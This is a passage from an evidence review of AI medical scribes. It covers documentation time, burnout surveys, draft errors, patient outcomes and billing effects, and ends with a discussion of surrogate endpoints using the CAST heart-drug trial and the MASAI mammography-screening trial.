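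Heavier users saved more time. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27.3 minutes less on documentation, but only about a third of those with access used it that often. If hospitals encouraged the others to use it more, they may save less time, because the heavy users may be clinicians whose kind of visit suits a scribe.

Clinicians at four of the five centres also chose whether to have a scribe. The analysis adjusts for fixed differences, such as one doctor always being slower than another, but not for changes that coincide with the decision, as when a doctor asks for a scribe after an unusually bad month. Trends before adoption were mostly similar in the two groups, which makes this less of a worry.

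Other studies with a comparison group also found small savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a rollout covering 3,442 physicians in which note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, a net saving of about 12 seconds per note. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, median note time fell by 0.5 minutes with a scribe and by 0.2 minutes without one. After-hours documentation per appointment did not change, though clinicians with a scribe finished their visit records about seven hours sooner than before.

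Reports from the second half of 2026 have not changed this picture. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that pajama time there fell by up to 16.6%. Both figures are best results rather than averages. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians, and Rotenstein and colleagues found a similar contrast. *Beyond Time Saved*, from October, cites a pooled analysis in which scribes moderately reduced documentation workload, but its studies varied widely and were generally of low quality.

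### The survey in which burnout fell by 13 points

The best-known burnout figures come from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), which surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before they received a scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how burnout would have changed among similar clinicians without a scribe. The participants were all volunteers, recruited by their health systems' own digital health leaders. Part of the fall in burnout may therefore come from enthusiasm for a new tool or recovery from an unusually stressful period, as may also be true in Cleveland Clinic's pilot.

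Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Of 451 clinicians who enrolled, 272 completed both surveys and 263 entered the analysis. A fall of 13 percentage points among 263 people is about 34 fewer people with burnout. If burnout did not change among the 188 clinicians left out, the fall across everyone who enrolled would be about 8 points. If the number with burnout rose by 34 among those 188, there would be no overall fall. There is no evidence of such a rise, but clinicians who gave up on the scribe had less reason to return the second survey.

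The headline result also depends on the threshold the researchers set for burnout. The average burnout score improved by only 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, but a small shift can move many people across a threshold if they start close to it. The mental load of writing notes improved much more, by 2.64 points, also on a ten-point scale.

Response rates were lower still in pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory, which together surveyed 1,430 clinicians. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that 30% of Mass General Brigham users answered at 42 days and 22% at 84 days. At Emory, 11% answered. According to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, the share of Emory clinicians who said documentation was good for their wellbeing rose from 1.6% to 32.3%, or from one person to roughly 20 among about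 60 respondents.

Pooling the studies doesn't solve these problems. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) pooled three studies of burnout prevalence, including the six-system survey and the Mass General Brigham pilot. The odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect at a new site would probably fall, ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds of burnout at a new hospital could fall by 94% or nearly quadruple. An interval based on only three studies is bound to be wide. The paper rated the certainty of the evidence as low for burnout and moderate for workload.

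Gong and colleagues' pooled result for work exhaustion, a fall of 0.35 points, looks stronger because it includes the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. But the third pooled study, Stanford's pilot of drafted replies to patients, did not test a scribe. Gong and colleagues also rate the UCLA trial's measurements at low risk of bias. That rating is fair for note time, which came from a log, but generous for burnout, because physicians rated their own exhaustion knowing whether they had a scribe.

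### Why burnout may fall more than time

Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout, but the study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". The UCLA trial supports her view. If time savings were the main cause of lower burnout, DAX users should have improved little more than the control group, but they improved at least as much as Nabla users. Time may matter more in Wisconsin, where clinicians saved about 22 minutes a day on notes.

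Lower mental load is a plausible explanation for the rest. A doctor without a scribe has to listen, remember and type at once, or reconstruct the conversation afterwards. Checking a draft may take nearly as long but be less demanding. Gordon says UW Health's scribe is meant to reduce this burden, and task load fell in both arms of the UCLA trial. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians' rating of how mentally demanding note-writing was fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale, and their sense of being rushed fell from 14.6 to 6.1. Reported burnout fell only from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

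The Hawaii results don't contradict the mental-load explanation, because burnout can have other causes that a lighter task doesn't remove. But they show that mental load and burnout can be only loosely connected. Checking the scribe's notes also takes mental effort, which Gong and colleagues call verification burden. None of the studies they reviewed measured it with a validated questionnaire.

Clinicians may also feel better because they can pay more attention to the patient. In the six-system survey, their rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose by about two points out of ten. Observers in Tan and Heng's Singapore study recorded more eye contact, while the total time per patient stayed about the same (13.2 minutes with the scribe, 13.7 without). Clinicians apparently used the time saved on notes for the rest of the visit. Some of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed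 after the trial also said they focused more on the patient.

I expect better contact with patients to make work more rewarding as well as less tiring, but fulfilment in the Wisconsin trial rose much less than exhaustion fell. In Hawaii, the share of patients who said their clinician had listened carefully did not change significantly. So paying more attention to patients may contribute to lower burnout, but it is probably not the main reason for it.

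It is harder to rule out that clinicians felt better because they expected the scribe to help. Doctors always know whether software is writing their notes, and many of these clinicians had volunteered because they wanted it. Those still waiting for the scribe in Wisconsin may have rated their work more harshly because they were waiting. Expectation would also explain why DAX and Nabla produced similar relief with different time savings, so the UCLA result can't separate its effect from that of lower mental load. Asking about mental load and burnout in the same survey doesn't help much either, because a clinician who likes the scribe may give better answers to every question.

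In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians' survey answers suggested a larger drop in after-hours work than the logs showed. Before the pilot, 25 of 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week in the record outside clinic hours. Afterwards, six did. Among the heaviest users, logged pajama time fell by only 3.6 minutes per scheduled day, or 18 minutes in a five-day week. The two measures cover somewhat different hours, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The surveys were also not anonymous, which may have encouraged polite answers.

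The Wisconsin researchers looked for a change in the effect over time and did not find one. This is some evidence that the relief is not only enthusiasm for a new tool, which should fade, though a 24-week trial could miss a slow decline.

Selection can explain much of the fall in burnout in the uncontrolled surveys, but not the difference between randomised groups. The Wisconsin result still applies only to clinicians who were willing to use a scribe, so a hospital that gives scribes to reluctant clinicians may see less benefit. The trials make it likely that scribes relieve exhaustion among willing users and that saved time is only part of the reason. They can't yet distinguish the effect of lower mental load from the effect of expecting the scribe to help.

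### Wellbeing as the goal

In the Wisconsin trial, wellbeing was chosen in advance as the primary outcome and measured with a questionnaire that the health system already gave its staff. The trial is therefore not open to the criticism that researchers turn to burnout as another convenient proxy when time savings are disappointing.

There is also a good argument for including wellbeing among the target outcomes, since exhaustion harms staff and a hospital is responsible for their working conditions. The problem is also large. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that nearly half of American physicians have symptoms of burnout, which costs an estimated $4.6 billion a year in turnover and reduced hours. In a survey cited by *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 31% of emergency physicians said they spent more than six hours a week charting after hours.

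On this view, self-report is the right way to measure the outcome. *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians* describes how the index used in Wisconsin was built, with separate questions on exhaustion, disengagement and fulfilment. It doesn't matter much whether relief comes from saved minutes or an easier task, and relief that begins because clinicians expect the scribe to help is still worth having if it lasts.

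Advocates often add that reducing burnout should make patients safer, because burnout is associated with medical errors. The evidence for this is weaker, since most of it correlates burnout with errors that doctors report themselves. Exhaustion may cause mistakes, but doctors who have made a mistake may also feel exhausted and remember it more readily. The case for improving doctors' wellbeing doesn't depend on this link.

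The benefit depends on whether the relief lasts and on what hospitals do with the time saved. None of the five centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe. A hospital that did might still save the same minutes on each note, but its doctors might not end the day less tired.

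## What do AI scribes change for patients and for the bill?

An AI scribe affects patients mainly through the note it drafts. The next clinician relies on that note to know what happened at the visit, and in the United States the insurer relies on it when deciding what to pay. AI drafts are mostly usable, but they leave things out and sometimes contain things nobody said. Researchers have measured very little of how these drafts affect patients. They know more about billing. Hospitals with scribes tend to bill more, but it isn't clear how much of the increase the scribes cause, or whether the higher bills are more accurate than the old ones.

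### Human and AI notes compared

The toughest test so far came from the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. Ashok Reddy and his colleagues published it in the Annals of Internal Medicine in April 2026. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) explains that they recorded five staged primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including pharmacists and nurses, write notes from the audio. According to NEJM Clinician, each visit produced 11 AI notes and three human ones, and six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. Two of the recordings had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and one had voices muffled by masks.

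The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five visits. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was largest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3, but that visit was not typical. Across all five visits, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five, so the average gap in total score was probably no more than about 12 points out of 50, which is still large.

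The raters scored unedited drafts, which clinicians are meant to correct before signing. Taylor Anderson, who led a similar study in 2025, says in Federal Practitioner that nobody has examined the edited notes that would go into the chart. The clinicians also had an easier job than usual, because they could listen to a recording without treating the patient. Contract terms prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual products, so a hospital can't tell from the study whether its own scribe was one of the better ones.

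AI notes have done better in comparisons with clinicians' everyday notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from a single outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, some of whom work for the scribe company Suki, found almost no difference over 97 visits. AI notes scored 4.20 out of 5 and notes drafted by specialists scored 4.25. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis in which AI notes were at least as good as manual ones. In 710 emergency visits described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were worse for children.

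The findings on thoroughness probably conflict because the AI notes were compared with different kinds of human notes. A clinician working from a recording with no patients waiting can write everything down, while one between appointments has to be brief. The comparison with everyday notes should matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe, but 18 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

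### What the drafts leave out and make up

An average score can hide a single dangerous mistake, so UC Davis Health asked its doctors to look for errors directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. They found that 18% of the checked drafts had omissions, 11.5% had invented content (hallucinations), and 9.3% had real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or should have left out.

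Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and a third omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Drafts with invented content were rarer than drafts with omissions, but physicians more often considered them dangerous, giving one of the two highest risk ratings to 9 of the 41 with invented content and 7 of the 64 with omissions. If the checked drafts were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error.

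These are errors in drafts, and nobody knows how many survived the doctor's review. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of drafts untouched. Such light editing isn't necessarily careless, since 68% of the checked drafts raised no concerns. The differences between physicians are more worrying, with average changes ranging from 2% to 69% of the words. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that a doctor who has just read 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth attentively. UCSF has no technical check that a physician has read a note before signing it.

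Omissions are also hard to count, because a doctor has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing, while an invented diagnosis is visible on the page. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot because the rest of the note still reads coherently. So the 18% is more likely too low than too high.

AI scribes miss some information because it isn't in the audio. In September 2026 Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh published a review of 27 articles on how health services are introducing scribes. The university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* explains that the tools can record what patients say but miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state, and that their summaries favour clinical facts over the patient's own account of being ill. Patients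 may also hold back about drug use, domestic abuse or mental health when they know software is recording them, so even a perfect transcript may leave these out.

Medical Economics adds that only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and that the review's account of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. The review therefore identifies plausible problems but gives little evidence of how common they are. Manual notes also omit much of the patient's story, so researchers would need to compare them with AI-generated notes before attributing omissions to the scribe.

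### What researchers have measured in patients

Researchers have measured satisfaction more than any other patient outcome, and the results are mildly positive or, as in Harvey and colleagues' Hawaii pilot, flat. *Beyond Time Saved* reports small improvements in some studies. One of them, at the University of Rochester, compared patients' ratings of 49 clinicians before and after the clinicians got a scribe, but had no control group.

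None of the six rollouts examined in *Beyond Time Saved* used an established questionnaire about communication between doctor and patient. Doctors' impressions can't substitute for one, because doctors and patients often disagree about how well they communicated. The rollouts also didn't compare results by the patient's language or background. That comparison matters because speech recognition, the first step in making a note, is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and it is unknown whether this produces worse notes for those patients.

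AI scribes may affect treatment. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Boston hospital systems. It matched AI-scribed visits to three groups of similar visits: those with a human scribe, those with no scribe in the same period, and those from before the scribes arrived. A language model estimated the level of psychiatric symptoms described in each note, and its estimates were higher for AI-scribed notes in all six categories. Yet doctors were less likely to respond with a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant at AI-scribed visits than at unscribed visits in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If they acted at 20% of unscribed visits, that would mean about 17% with an AI scribe. Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference.

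Perhaps, as Hassey and Gooch fear, doctors think less about symptoms they don't write down themselves. The scribe may also record passing remarks about sleep or worry that a doctor would leave out, but this would explain only the extra symptoms, not the missing treatment. Nobody assigned the scribes at random, so the doctors who used them may simply have been slower to prescribe. The study also did not establish whether patients fared worse, and some may have avoided a drug they didn't need.

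Published studies have not established how AI scribes affect the outcomes that matter most: whether patients understand their condition better, whether doctors who use scribes miss fewer diagnoses, and whether anyone's health improves or suffers.

The computer scientists Anna Goldenberg and Jenna Wiens wrote a short commentary on this gap in Nature Medicine in April 2026. They asked whether AI is improving healthcare, and *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026) reports their answer that in many cases nobody knows. ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports Wiens's view that hospitals have adopted AI quickly and sometimes without enough scrutiny. A tool can be accurate and popular with staff without changing diagnosis or treatment. Scribes are one of their examples. According to Developments Today's *The key question is no longer whether medical AI works in principle*, Goldenberg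 and Wiens argue that clinicians' satisfaction and early signs of lower burnout do not show what happens to patients.

A hospital that buys a scribe to relieve its doctors doesn't have to show that patients get healthier, but it does need evidence that the scribe doesn't harm them. A survey showing that doctors are content doesn't provide that evidence.

A trial would need about 580,000 patients to detect a change in a rare harm from 1.8% to 2.0%, and the largest users of scribes have enough patients for that. Medical Economics reports that 7,260 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, used scribes in more than 2.5 million patient encounters over 14 months. If Kaiser had chosen at random which physicians got the scribe first, it could have looked for harms of that size.

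### How a fuller note raises a bill

American clinics bill most office visits at one of several levels, which run from code 99211 to 99215 for returning patients. Since 2021, the right level has depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The clinic needs a note that supports the level it bills.

Suppose a patient comes in with a sprained ankle, and the doctor also notices that her blood pressure is out of control and changes the dose of her medication. A hurried doctor may mention only the ankle in the note, which would support a level 3 visit. An AI scribe records the whole conversation and includes the blood pressure and the new dose, which can support level 4. The care is the same, but the bill is higher. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* illustrates the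 difference between two codes with a range of $10 to $40, a small amount that adds up over millions of visits.

Advisory Board (2026) describes two other ways scribes can raise the total bill. Scribes often suggest billing codes that the physician would not have added, and a physician who spends less time on notes may see more patients. The added codes, like the fuller note, raise coding intensity, which is how severe or complex visits and diagnoses look in the codes sent to insurers. Extra visits raise the total bill without making any single visit look more complex.

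For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a fixed price based on a category called a diagnosis-related group. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move the admission into a more expensive tier. A scribe adds detail to the record, and separate coding software can then search the record and the laboratory results for further diagnoses to bill.

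### What happened to billing

The most direct estimate of the effect on revenue comes from a UCSF study by A Jay Holmgren and colleagues, which covered 1,565 physicians and more than 1.2 million outpatient encounters. Each week, physicians who adopted a scribe saw 0.80 more patients and generated 1.81 more relative value units, the points that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses to price doctors' services. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32.35 per unit, that comes to $3,044 per physician over 52 weeks, which Medical Economics describes as roughly the cost of the tool. Holidays would reduce this figure a little, but it could also be higher because private insurers generally pay more than Medicare.

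The gain works out to about 2.3 units per extra visit. If an ordinary visit at UCSF is worth less than that, some of the gain must come from physicians doing more in each visit or billing it at a higher level. UCSF acknowledges that the study cannot separate extra services from changes in coding, and that the adopters were volunteers at a single health system. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims. This suggests the notes supported the codes, but it is weak evidence that the codes were right, because the scribe had drafted the notes.

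Other estimates are larger. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, describes a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology. One health system in the report gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. Wennberg and colleagues quote a scribe vendor's claim of $13,000 per clinician per year. Vendors have a reason to advertise their best results, but the claim also shows that they present higher billing as a selling point.

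Trilliant Health, a healthcare analytics company, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. The analysis had no comparison group, and much of the period came before the scribes. Trilliant itself says that adoption accelerated only in about the last two years and that the billing rules changed in 2021.

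Billing levels were also rising elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4 visits by established patients grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in American physician offices between 2018 and 2023. That rise of 6.5 points in five years, for one code and with no selection for scribe use, doesn't look very different from the six systems' rise of 7 to 12 points in six years for two codes. Based on these numbers, scribes may have added little or nothing to the trend for established patients before 2025.

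The insurers' evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of companies that cover one in three Americans, and its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. In an analysis for Blue Health Intelligence, Wennberg and colleagues used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions coded as complex rose most, it went from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. The contrast alone proves little, because the first group was selected for its large increases.

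Their maternity figures are more revealing. In hospitals where the diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Some of the growth in diagnoses was probably catching up, because the other hospitals had started at 7.9%. A missing transfusion also doesn't prove that a diagnosis was false, since even in those other hospitals at most about one in seven patients coded with anaemia had one. An audit by a Blue Cross plan is stronger evidence. The plan checked maternity patients coded with this anaemia at one hospital system with unusually fast growth, and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria. However, the plan stood to save money from that finding and had picked an extreme case.

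The national totals are much less certain. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing...*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending may be tied to AI-enabled coding, of which $663 million was for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. A later estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), is $942 million for the association's member companies between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, which the association says may be derived from a single laboratory value. Software can find such diagnoses by searching test results, without recording a conversation, so much of the $942 million may be unrelated to scribes.

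An insurance claim doesn't show whether software drafted the visit note. If claims for high-level visits rise after a hospital buys a scribe, the rise could also come from older patients, new billing rules, other coding software or a trend that had already begun. To isolate the scribe's effect, researchers need to know which clinicians used it and when, and to compare their billing with that of similar clinicians who didn't. They would then have to check whether the extra codes match what happened in the visits. NIHCM's *The Effect of Ambient AI Scribes on Productivity, Coding Intensity, and Spending* describes a 2026 grant to Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota to study how scribes affect visit numbers, diagnoses, high-level visits and spending.

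### Are the new bills more accurate?

Hospitals reply that the fuller notes record work that doctors used to do without billing. Trilliant considers this likely and suggests that some doctors billed too little because their notes were incomplete or because they feared accusations of fraud. It also argues that fraud would have required a conspiracy among unrelated hospitals or vendors. That argument is weak because hospitals that all earn more from higher codes can drift into overbilling independently, especially if they buy similar software.

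The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that hospital patients are sicker than they used to be, because the population is ageing and simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the billing categories of their admissions, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The association's point that insurers also code aggressively is better supported. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses, and a federal advisory commission attributed $40 billion in overpayments to such coding.

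Each side is probably right about some of the bills. Recordings could help settle which ones, and Trilliant argues that insurers who suspect fraud can use the scribe's record of the visit to audit a claim. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress, warns in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy and considers the overall effect on health spending uncertain. It says scribes may make notes more detailed and accurate, but errors could harm patients or lead insurers to pay too much or too little.

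### A gain for the hospital and a cost to the payer

The $3,044 that a UCSF physician brings in is a return on investment for the hospital but an expense for Medicare or an insurer. Cleveland Clinic and its vendor measure their scribe's value partly by financial indicators, and a hospital that does this can count higher bills as a success whatever caused them. The effect on the patient depends on where the money came from.

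| Source of the extra revenue | Hospital | Payer | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more visit | Earns a fee | Pays for a visit | Gets an appointment |
| Work that older notes left out | Earns money for work it used to do unpaid | Pays more for the same care | Has the same care and a fuller record |
| A code that overstates the care | Earns money it isn't owed | Pays for care nobody gave | Has the same care and a misleading record |

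Only the extra visit gives patients more care. The other two move money from payers to hospitals, fairly in one case and unfairly in the other. Patients can also pay, directly if their insurance doesn't cover the whole bill, and otherwise through premiums and taxes. A false diagnosis that raises a bill also stays in the patient's record, where it may mislead the next doctor.

AJMC (2026) reports that actuaries at 27 American health plans ranked AI tools for increasing providers' revenue as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027. This is a forecast by insurers, who pay the bills, and it covers more than scribes. According to the American Hospital Association, some insurers have responded with software that automatically pays high-level claims at a lower rate without anyone reading the notes. Hospitals then have to file appeals, which adds paperwork.

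## When can an early measure stand in for a patient's health?

An early measure can stand in for health when trials that recorded both have shown that treatments that improve the measure also improve health. Blood pressure meets this standard, because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes. Most measures of medical AI don't, including the minutes that AI scribes save. Doctors are strict about these stand-ins, which they call surrogate endpoints, partly because of a heart trial in which the surrogate improved but more patients died.

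### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Suppressing the beats with a drug therefore seemed likely to save lives.

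The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in June 1987 with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to Veeva's trial register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients a drug openly and randomised only those who responded to it. The drugs had therefore already worked, by the surrogate measure, in everyone who entered the comparison.

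The researchers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, against 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped the moricizine part of the trial in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

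Echt and colleagues could not explain the harm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes it to the poor blood supply and scarring left by a heart attack. It also criticizes guidelines for extending the warning to patients with other heart conditions without relevant data. The criticism is fair, because evidence about a surrogate, whether favorable or unfavorable, applies to particular treatments and patients.

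A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had the additional problem that it could measure arrhythmias only in survivors. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The trial's researchers called lorcainide effective against arrhythmia. But by then, nine of the 48 patients who started on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had killed the patients with the worst rhythms, the share with severe arrhythmias would have fallen among the rest.

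### What a surrogate has to satisfy

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A surrogate is valid if testing a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of the treatment's effect on the target outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the target outcome, such as death. P(T | S) is the probability of T among patients with a given value of S. Statisticians usually break Prentice's definition down into four conditions:

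| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | P(S \| Z) ≠ P(S) |
| The treatment changes the target outcome | P(T \| Z) ≠ P(T) |
| The surrogate is related to the target outcome | P(T \| S) ≠ P(T) |
| Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the target outcome | P(T \| S, Z) = P(T \| S) |

The heart drugs suppressed extra beats but raised the death rate, even though patients with more extra beats were more likely to die. If the drugs had affected deaths only by suppressing the beats, fewer patients would have died. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way.

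In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 untreated patients have frequent extra heartbeats. A drug reduces that to 100 in 1,000 but raises every patient's risk of dying by five percentage points.

| | Deaths among patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 70 of 1,000 |
| With the drug | 15 of 100 (15%) | 81 of 900 (9%) | 96 of 1,000 |

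Patients with few extra beats are safer in both rows. A researcher who had studied only untreated patients would expect the drug to cut deaths from 70 to 46 (10% of 100 plus 4% of 900), but deaths rise to 96. Studying only treated patients wouldn't reveal the harm either, because those with few extra beats still do better, so the researcher has to compare deaths between treated and untreated patients.

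So a correlation between the surrogate and health across patients is not enough, because it can arise even when the surrogate has no effect on health. For example, a badly scarred heart may cause both extra beats and an early death, and suppressing the beats doesn't remove the scar.

Prentice's conditions are hard to apply. To check them, researchers need a trial with enough deaths to show an effect, which is the kind of trial they hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. They also can't prove that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on survival, because failing to detect a remaining effect doesn't rule one out.

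Statisticians therefore also compare whole trials. Each trial provides one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on health, and across many trials they fit a line:

effect on health = a + b × effect on surrogate

If the trials lie close to this line, researchers can use it to predict the effect on health in a new trial that measured only the surrogate. The slope b is how much health improves for each unit of improvement in the surrogate. The intercept a is the expected effect on health of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the treatments affect health in a way the surrogate does not capture.

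This is better evidence than a correlation between patients because each point comes from a randomised comparison. Scarred hearts should be about equally common in both arms of a trial, so they can't create the pattern. But the prediction is reliable only for treatments similar to those already tested. A new drug with a new side effect may fall far from the line.

### Breast screening: from fewer readings to fewer missed cancers?

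Swedish researchers have measured how much work one AI tool saves, as well as outcomes close to, but short of, patients' health. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

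*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) is a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. This is a real benefit where radiologists are scarce, but fewer readings could also mean more missed cancers. There was no sign of that, as radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without.

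Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, in the full trial, screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, while screening without it found 262 among 52,872. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false alarms did not increase significantly.

Finding more cancers doesn't always make women healthier. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so treating them doesn't help. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless; this is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the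 women benefited.

The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

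ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial did not establish this, since its interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. It did show that AI was not much worse. Lång and colleagues had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in view of the saved work, and the upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and some women might think that too many.

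There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, but there would have been about 76 fewer if all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening. The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and finding those early may help. Some may have been harmless, and some of the difference between the two counts may be due to chance.

Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, because researchers calculate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. This makes the trial's increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, harder to interpret.

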